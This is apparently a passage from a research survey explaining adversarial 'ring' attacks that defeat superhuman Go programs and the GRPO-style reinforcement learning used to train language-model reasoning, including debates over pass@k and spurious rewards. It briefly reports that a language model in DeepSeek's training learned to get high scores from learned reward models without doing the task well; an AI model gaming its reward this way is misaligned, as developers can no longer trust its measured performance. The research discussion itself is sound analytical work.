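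Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. It beats KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness in KataGo's play.

People can exploit the same weakness. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used ring attacks against several leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Because people can learn the exploit and use it against different programs, it can't depend on a rare sequence of moves.

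### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which eventually lost all 50 test games against a newer network using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

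Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The first alternated attack and defence over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The second defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points, and information about a large group spreads across the board gradually. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so they trained one to play Go from scratch. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768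 visits.

They then trained new adversaries against all three.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move for the defender | Games won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studying ring positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Studying ring positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Studying ring positions (May 2024 network) | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
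| Repeated attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Repeated attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring around small groups on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The other five attacks are variations on the ring.

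The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The elongated ring that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But an attacker needs only one attack that works. The adversary in the last attack on this defence used about a quarter of the computing that had gone into its target.

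The transformer result counts against the idea that convolution caused the problem. Even the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite never having encountered it before.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training. The May 2024 network, released after that change, lost 56% of its games against the oblong ring.

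### What kind of failure this is

Tseng and colleagues say the networks fail to represent ring shapes, a concept amateurs easily learn. The way the defences failed supports this. KataGo learned to defend against one variation on the ring and then lost to the next, although the variations look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to handle. A player who understood that a ring, like any other group, needs empty points next to it would not have to learn about oblong rings separately.

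KataGo does encode something about rings, though, and this may distort its evaluation. Wang and colleagues compared its activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. At layer 26, a few groups of activations differed sharply. Training on ring positions changed those activations in much the same way as breaking the ring did. A probe for rings, like the ones McGrath and colleagues used for chess concepts, could help to distinguish a missing representation from a misleading one.

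A more forgiving interpretation is that the ring is like an optical illusion. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards, but this doesn't mean that people lack a concept of length. A system can be generally reliable and still go wrong in unusual cases. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the ring before they did, which suggests that it seldom decides ordinary games. Shih and colleagues found that a program that solves Go puzzles also misjudged rare patterns. The puzzles they studied included one in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones to capture some in return.

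The comparison with illusions holds only partly. A person who suspects an illusion can check with a ruler. KataGo's nearest equivalent is its search, and it still lost most games with ten million visits. People can also explain the ring attack to a novice, who can then defend against it, while KataGo remained vulnerable after training on many examples. The weakness went unnoticed for years because the pattern is rare, but rarity does not explain why it was so hard to remove.

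Self-play could also be the cause. The vulnerable programs whose training is public learned this way, and Tseng and colleagues think it is a likely explanation once convolution is ruled out. The same network plays both sides, so if it wrongly rates a ring as safe, it also rates an attack on the ring as pointless. Neither side then tries the attack, and no result corrects the mistake. An idealised form of self-play leads in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only a tiny part of the game.

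Self-play can't be the whole explanation either. During the repeated attack and defence, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an opponent that did attack rings, and the resulting program still lost to new versions of the attack. The most plausible account is that self-play kept KataGo from encountering attacks on rings, and that the network then learned too narrowly from the examples it was given. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which would help to show how much of the weakness comes from self-play.

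### How both findings can be true of one network

The two kinds of study sample very different positions. McGrath and colleagues took positions from human games, and Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela had solved. The ring adversary trained for the equivalent of six years on a single graphics processor, with a reward for reaching positions that KataGo would lose.

Suppose a network evaluates every kind of position well except rings, which occur in one ordinary game out of 10,000. A probe tested on 30,000 positions from different games would be tested on about three rings at most, and failing on all of them would lower the probe's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The program's win rate in ordinary play would hardly change, but an opponent who could create a ring in every game would win nearly every time.

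A program can look ahead well and still make such a mistake, because it has to judge the positions it foresees. If it wrongly rates a ring as safe, looking five moves ahead produces plans that rely on the ring being safe. The program discovers the error only when its search reaches the capture. This fits KataGo's sudden loss of confidence just before the end and the gradual fall in the adversary's win rate as KataGo searches more.

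KataGo's combination of strength and failure is consistent with Dellsén's account, in which understanding depends on having an accurate and comprehensive model. KataGo's model of Go is much better than an amateur's across most of the game, but it is wrong about one dependence relation that the amateur knows. The attacks show that superhuman results don't guarantee a model without large gaps.

Most of the evidence for structure comes from chess networks, while the evidence for the gap comes from Go, so chess networks might have no comparable weakness. The AlphaZero method itself is not immune, though. Wang and colleagues cite another team's attack on a replica of AlphaZero that played Go. The attack won 90% of games when the replica used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

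For chess, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) comes closest to showing both things in a single network. It repeats the analyses by Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to test whether the look-ahead fails or works but is then overridden. According to its subtitle, the look-ahead is overridden by learned priors, meaning the network's learned tendency to favor certain moves. If that is right, a network can compute the consequences of a good move and still play a different one.

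## How a checked answer changes a language model

In RLVR, a language model gets one mark for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. The training algorithm has to convert that mark into changes in the probability of each token, usually without a search like AlphaZero's to pick out the good moves. The usual algorithm is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced.

### One GRPO step

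For a single problem, a GRPO step goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of G attempts, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software computes each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights to make every token more likely in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely in attempts with a negative one.

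Suppose that two attempts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

| Correct attempts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
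| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

So a rare success gets a strong push upwards, and a rare failure gets an equally strong push downwards.

Before GRPO, developers mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which estimates the expected reward with a second neural network, much as AlphaZero's value estimate predicts the result of a game. This network is typically about as large as the language model itself, and it is hard to train because it must predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a reasoning model often revises its earlier steps, which makes the prediction even harder. GRPO replaces the network's estimate with the group's mean reward. GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly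 practical, since PPO nearly matched it after careful tuning in DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems.

### The objective

In full, GRPO adjusts the model's weights θ to raise

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min( rᵢₜAᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢₜ } ],

with rᵢₜ = p_new / p_old and Dᵢₜ = p_ref / p_new − log(p_ref / p_new) − 1.

E is the average over problems and the groups of attempts at them. The first sum runs over the G attempts, and the second runs over the tokens in attempt yᵢ, which has length |yᵢ|. Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage. For each token, p_new is the probability the model gives it now, p_old is the probability the model gave it when it generated the attempt, and p_ref is the probability given by a reference model, usually a copy saved at the start of training. Developers choose the constants ε and β.

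Without the clipping and the last term, J would be the average of the ratio times the advantage. Training could raise J by making tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

Clipping limits how far these updates push a token's probability. Generating attempts is slow, so developers produce many at once and use them for several updates. DeepSeek generated 8,192 at a time and split them among 16 updates, so by the last update the model already differed from the version that generated them. If a token had a probability of 0.30 and the clipping range ε is 0.2, raising it above 0.36 in a correct attempt adds nothing to the training objective, and neither does lowering it below 0.24 in a wrong one. The choice of ε varies widely. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, DeepSeek set it to 10, which allows an elevenfold rise and sets no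 effective lower limit. DeepSeek found that smaller values stopped many tokens from contributing to learning, while larger ones could make training unstable.

The last term penalises drift from the reference model. D is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference probability is 0.2 and the new one is 0.4, D is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. The penalty comes from training on human preferences, where the model that predicts those preferences becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that a verifier following fixed rules doesn't have this problem, so RLVR can drop the penalty and save the memory the reference model uses.

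### Problems that are too hard or too easy

If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, apart from the effect of any drift penalty. The standard deviation is also zero, and *AgentMath* (2025) describes adding a small constant to it to keep the division stable.

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards and ignoring clipping and the penalty, the update from one problem equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average change that would make the correct attempts more likely and the average change that would make the wrong ones more likely. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when half the attempts are correct. A more uneven split makes the update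 smaller, although the few attempts in the minority have large advantages.

If the model's success rate is s, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability s^G + (1 − s)^G. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight contains a success with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. The model would need about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to find one correct answer to learn from. If it fails only once in 1,000 tries, mixed groups are just as rare, but the model has little left to learn.

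Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with records of how often the language model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would yield no learning signal. With groups of 64, 17% would still yield none, mostly because the model had solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never. These figures describe one fixed model. During training, the share of problems that the model always solves grows.

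When groups are large, dividing by the standard deviation also makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin √s instead of the average success rate, s. Both averages are highest when the model solves every problem, but with the division, an extra percentage point on a problem counts more than twice as much at a success rate of 5% or 95% as at 50%. Liu and colleagues consider this a bias and remove the division in their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right").

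The extra weight may help with hard problems, though. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO brought the hardest quarter of 6,000 problems to an average success rate of 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. The simulation gave each problem a separate success rate, so it left out the way progress on one problem can help or harm another in a real language model.

### Credit for whole attempts

The advantage Aᵢ in the objective has no token index, so every token in an attempt gets the same credit, whether it helped state the key idea, contributed to a mistake or added nothing.

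The four attempts at the sum of the primes below 20 had rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The first attempt's correct list of primes gets +1. So do the fourth attempt's false claim that 1 is a prime and the addition error that offset it. The second attempt made the same false claim but added correctly, and both steps get −1. In this group, the pushes for and against the false claim therefore roughly cancel.

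As with the bad moves in AlphaGo's won games, much of this evens out over many attempts. Counting 1 as a prime usually leads to the wrong total, so training will eventually discourage it. But training doesn't consistently encourage or discourage steps that make no difference to the answer, so pointless remarks can survive. An unsound step will become more common if it tends to accompany right answers, because training, as Lambert describes it, makes behaviours more likely when they are correlated with correct answers. For instance, if every answer in a training set is a whole number, rounding a messy result to the nearest integer could raise the success rate, although nothing in the problem justifies it.

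AlphaGo had about 150 moves per game to credit in this way. A chain of thought can have tens of thousands of tokens, and *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites research suggesting that success often depends on a few of them. Most of the credit then goes to tokens that had little effect on the outcome.

*DeepSeekMath* also tried a finer method, in which a second model scored every step. These scores were adjusted for the group's average and spread, and each token's advantage was the sum of the adjusted scores from its step onwards. For R1's reasoning tasks, DeepSeek abandoned learned scoring models because in long training runs the language model learned to get high scores from them without doing the task well. Retraining them was also expensive. The marks DeepSeek used instead were harder to exploit but assigned credit less precisely.

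### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented demonstration of the method is R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. DeepSeek trained it from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. DeepSeek reasoned that human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model might need to learn.

DeepSeek prompted the model only to write out its reasoning and then an answer, each between markers, and weighted the rewards for the answer and the format equally. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The run took around 198 hours on 512 processors and cost $202,000 by DeepSeek's estimate, not counting the base model. The drift penalty was very weak (β = 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every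 400 steps, so little kept the model close to its starting point.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, the average success rate per attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

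Some AIME problems might have been in the base model's training text. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with test questions, but it concedes that this cannot catch paraphrases. A Chinese national olympiad from 2024 is a better test because it took place after the cutoff for the base model's training data, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it. Memorised answers therefore can't account for the whole result, but the score doesn't show whether the model gained new abilities or learned to use old ones more reliably.

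The model's responses also grew steadily longer over the run, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one attempt at an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started over from the original equation. DeepSeek had not given it examples of this behavior to imitate during the reinforcement learning.

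DeepSeek presents these changes as the model developing advanced strategies by itself, but that description calls for caution. Longer responses would raise the word counts even if the model reflected no more often per page. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the late surge in "wait" may be partly due to the higher limit.

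Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, and found that its responses already included a fair number of passages with "aha", "wait" and attempts to verify its work. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model's training text contained a great deal of reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. So R1-Zero's training made existing self-checking more frequent. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it.

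They also suspect that the algorithm itself lengthens responses. GRPO's objective divides each attempt's contribution by its length. If two wrong attempts each have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000, each token in the longer attempt gets a push only a tenth as strong. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones. Among correct attempts, the division favours short ones. Dr. GRPO removes the division, and wrong responses then stop getting longer. How much this explains about R1-Zero is uncertain, because the objective in *DeepSeek-R1*, unlike the one in *DeepSeekMath*, does not show a division by length.

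So longer working and more frequent uses of "wait" are weak evidence of better reasoning on their own, though the gain in accuracy is still real.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1's reasoning easier to read, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which people and another model had rewritten in a conversational style. It also rewarded the model for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced its performance. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek says this vivid style mainly reflects its engineering choices and warns against taking it as a sign of human-like intelligence.

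### What later versions change

Other researchers had trouble repeating DeepSeek's results. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports that ordinary GRPO brought the base model Qwen2.5-32B to only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. The team's revised algorithm, also called DAPO, drops the drift penalty and makes four other changes:

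- **A higher upper limit for clipping.** With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, but a token at 0.9 has no limit in practice, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. The usual limit thus holds back rare tokens, which may begin a new approach, and the attempts in a group become nearly identical. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability and leaves the lower one alone.
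- **Dynamic sampling.** The software discards groups that are all right or all wrong and generates more until the batch is full of mixed ones.
- **Equal weight for every token.** DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each attempt's own length, so tokens in long attempts count as much as those in short ones.
- **Gentler treatment of overlong attempts.** The usual penalty for hitting the length limit can punish sound reasoning just for being long. DAPO phases the penalty in as an attempt approaches the limit.

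The team added the changes one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring attempts cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + higher upper limit for clipping | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Each figure includes the changes above it, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. Still, scores differed by 20 points with the same base model and the same kind of reward. A disappointing result from RLVR may therefore reflect the training set-up more than what the model could learn.

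Much of the research published in 2026 keeps this basic design and tries to get more information out of each group. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on dynamic sampling and strengthens the signal from difficult problems. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* trains a model, then trains a second from the same base model with the first as a guide. In one of every 16 attempts, the guide replaces tokens that are much more probable under the second model than under the guide. The second model learns from this attempt only if the answer is correct, and the replacements stop after 60 training steps.

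*Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses the agreement between a group's attempts. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised a small model's average success rate by 6.0 points over GRPO (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.6). The chance that at least one of four attempts was correct rose by only 2.1 points.

*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for problems that a model almost never solves. The researchers train a second copy of the model to break a problem into simpler questions. When too few attempts in a group succeed, the first model tries again with these questions as hints, then learns to produce its successful solutions without them. The verifier marked some of these solutions correct because their final answers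 were right, even though they overlooked cases that the hints had not mentioned. Chen and colleagues expected that training directly on these flawed solutions would make the model worse, so they attached a separate prompt to the hinted solutions to keep the two ways of solving problems apart.

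## Whether the training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

R1-Zero's success rate on AIME problems rose from 16% to 78% during training. A model could improve that much by learning to solve problems that used to be beyond it, or by consistently solving problems it used to solve only occasionally. If training only makes a model use its good methods more often, then any understanding those methods involve came from learning to predict text, and the higher score is mostly evidence of greater reliability.

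### How one score can rise while another falls

Researchers try to tell the difference with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of its attempts and a harder one on 2%. After training, it solves the easier problem 95% of the time and the harder one never. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, because even on the harder one its chance of failing every time is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%. The trained model still solves only the easier one.

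| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, average pass@k | 16% | 42% | 64% | 86% | 99.7% |
| Trained model, average pass@k | 47.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The base model does better than the trained model once each gets seven or more attempts. GRPO can easily produce this pattern because a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. With groups of eight, every attempt at the harder problem would fail 85% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same weights and can remove a rare approach that used to work.

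Which score matters in practice depends on whether users have a checker. A programmer with a good set of tests can run 256 attempts and keep one that passes. Without the tests, the programmer would struggle to pick out a correct solution that appears in only 2% of attempts.

Pass@k can also understate or overstate what a model can do. A score of 0% means only that no attempt succeeded, not that s is zero. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average would still fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Lucky guesses can also raise the score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@256 of 23%.

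### What base models can do with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that real models show the same crossover as the example. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and Meta's Llama model with 8 billion, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models led when given few attempts, but the base models caught up and then passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming problems and problems with pictures.

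They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Training for too long on the same 2,000 problems may therefore have caused part of the loss.

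Models solve mostly the same problems before and after training. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

The same work includes a comparison with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect abilities that training adds, so finding none after RLVR is more informative.

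Yue and colleagues conclude that a trained model's reasoning stays within the bounds of its base model. They argue that attempts unlike the base model's usual output are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training rarely moves the model far from that output. As evidence, they show that the base model assigns a fairly high average probability per token to the trained model's solutions. But this test covered only two problems, and an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few very improbable ones. They also leave open whether training on a larger scale would change the result. When they increased the group size from 8 attempts to 32, pass@128 improved a little, but the base model still scored higher.

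### Counting only sound reasoning

In these comparisons, a base model gets credit for any attempt that ends in the right number, even one like the sum of primes, where two mistakes cancelled out. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the chain of thought is correct as well.

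With up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, there was too much reasoning for people to check it all, so Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from a later version of R1. The model judged each chain of thought several times. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require at least one, a majority, or all of these verdicts to be favourable. They also checked some of the model's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

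The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with the version the DAPO team had trained on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. When answers counted only if their reasoning was also sound, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets of competition problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

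Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading some solutions themselves. On AIME 2024 problems that a model rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution to five of six problems for the base model and four of six for the trained one. This sample is tiny, and the models were smaller than the ones Wen and colleagues compared. Wen and colleagues have far more data, but all of it depends on their judge. A judge that learned from R1's solutions might more readily approve a trained model's long, explicit working than a base model's untidy working, and repeated votes would not remove that bias. Programming problems provide a check on both studies because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the crossover there too, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. In the later version of their study, published at ICLR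 2026, Wen and colleagues report that RLVR does extend what models can solve in programming as well as mathematics.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO tends to favour sound reasoning even though the reward doesn't measure it. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. If α is greater than β and the groups are large, sound attempts have a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage. For example, if α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and one attempt in five is sound, the mean reward is 0.42, so the average advantage is +0.97 for sound attempts and −0.24 for unsound ones.

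The proof shows how sound reasoning can become more common without anyone grading it. It does not show that a model acquires solutions it never produced before, because training cannot reward an attempt that never occurs. It also does not show that unsound reasoning will disappear. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, success rates on the easier training problems were mostly close to 100% after 180 steps, yet a substantial share of the correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. By then nearly every attempt at these problems earned the reward, so the reward no longer separated sound attempts from unsound ones.

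### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Pass@k counts successes but doesn't show how training changed the text that led to them. To study that change, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write solutions but replaced some of its tokens with the trained version's choices. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO, which raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

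The replacement works one token at a time:

1. Both models process the text so far, and the software notes which next token each considers most probable.
2. If the two tokens are the same, the base model samples the next token in its usual way.
3. If they differ, the trained model's token goes into the text, and both models continue from there.

About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, and pass@1 reached 18.4%. That recovers 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). Zhang and colleagues then tried cruder kinds of help:

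| What the base model received | pass@1 |
| --- | --- |
| No help | 10.0% |
| "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then its own most probable token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| *Trained model on its own* | 19.3% |

The trained model habitually begins with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The word contains no mathematics and was the same for every problem, so the base model already had the abilities behind this improvement. The 35% figure is rough, though. The base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

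The later replacements added another 5.2 points, more than half of the total gain, and they are harder to interpret. Four percent is about 250 tokens in a response of average length. That may be enough to add skill, as it would be if a grandmaster chose one in 25 of a weaker player's moves. The replacements also changed what the base model wrote next, and its responses became nearly twice as long.

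Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the replacements in these responses were ordinary changes of wording. Opening and pause words such as "Wait" made up less than 3%, though some came at important points. In one response, the trained model's "Wait" followed a total of 809 and introduced a check for double counting. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's score by more than half, so the benefit depends on timing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, training adds something, even though the base model could already carry out the checks.

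They also tested the simplest version of the idea that training only makes a model's already probable responses more probable. A sampling method that favours those responses raised the base model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, by about 2 points, compared with about 13 for training. The sampling method brought no consistent gain on AIME.

With more attempts, the results were:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
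| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model drew level with the trained one at k = 256, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Yet the base model with borrowed tokens solved 6.1 points more than the trained model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). It also solved 5.9 points more than the base model alone, but there the interval just includes zero. Using the trained model for 92% of whole responses and the base model for the rest gave only 61.5%, so the advantage came from combining them within a response. (It was also expensive, because both models had to run for every token.)

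This makes a tie at large k harder to interpret. The trained model's choices were useful even though it solved no more problems than its base model. But its responses were less varied, with 16 responses to a problem beginning in 3.2 different ways on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. Lost variety may account for some of the missing solutions, but probably not all, because when Yue and colleagues restored their trained model's variety by making its sampling more random, it still fell behind.

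### Rewards that ignore the answer

If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, the reward might not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
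| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A coin flip | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 points |

Much of the explanation is that the model already tended to write Python code and predict its output, though it could not run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses. It was right on 61% of the responses with code and 28% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training.

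Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of existing habits under random rewards to clipping, which limits how far a round of updates can usefully push a token's probability. Once the probability passes the upper or lower limit, only updates that push it back still have an effect. For a token of middling probability, the effects of the two limits balance. A token that is already very probable can never reach its upper limit, so clipping only corrects it upward, which strengthens habits that are already strong. When they switched clipping off, scores rose in some runs and fell in others by chance.

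This mechanism is disputed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the bias from clipping is too weak to teach a model anything directly. They argue that it mostly makes responses less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve performance and sometimes worsened it.

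Shao and colleagues found that the effect depended on the model family. Random and wrong-answer rewards almost never helped Llama models or OLMo2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. Chen, Li and colleagues, however, report gains from random rewards with a Llama model, so it is not settled which models benefit. Still, researchers had drawn many conclusions about RLVR from Qwen models alone. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues say that such gains on Qwen need not reflect any real improvement in capability.

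Another objection is that Qwen's training data already contained the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for a Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen's training, Qwen's figures fell to zero and 2%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers, and traces the switch to particular layers of the network.

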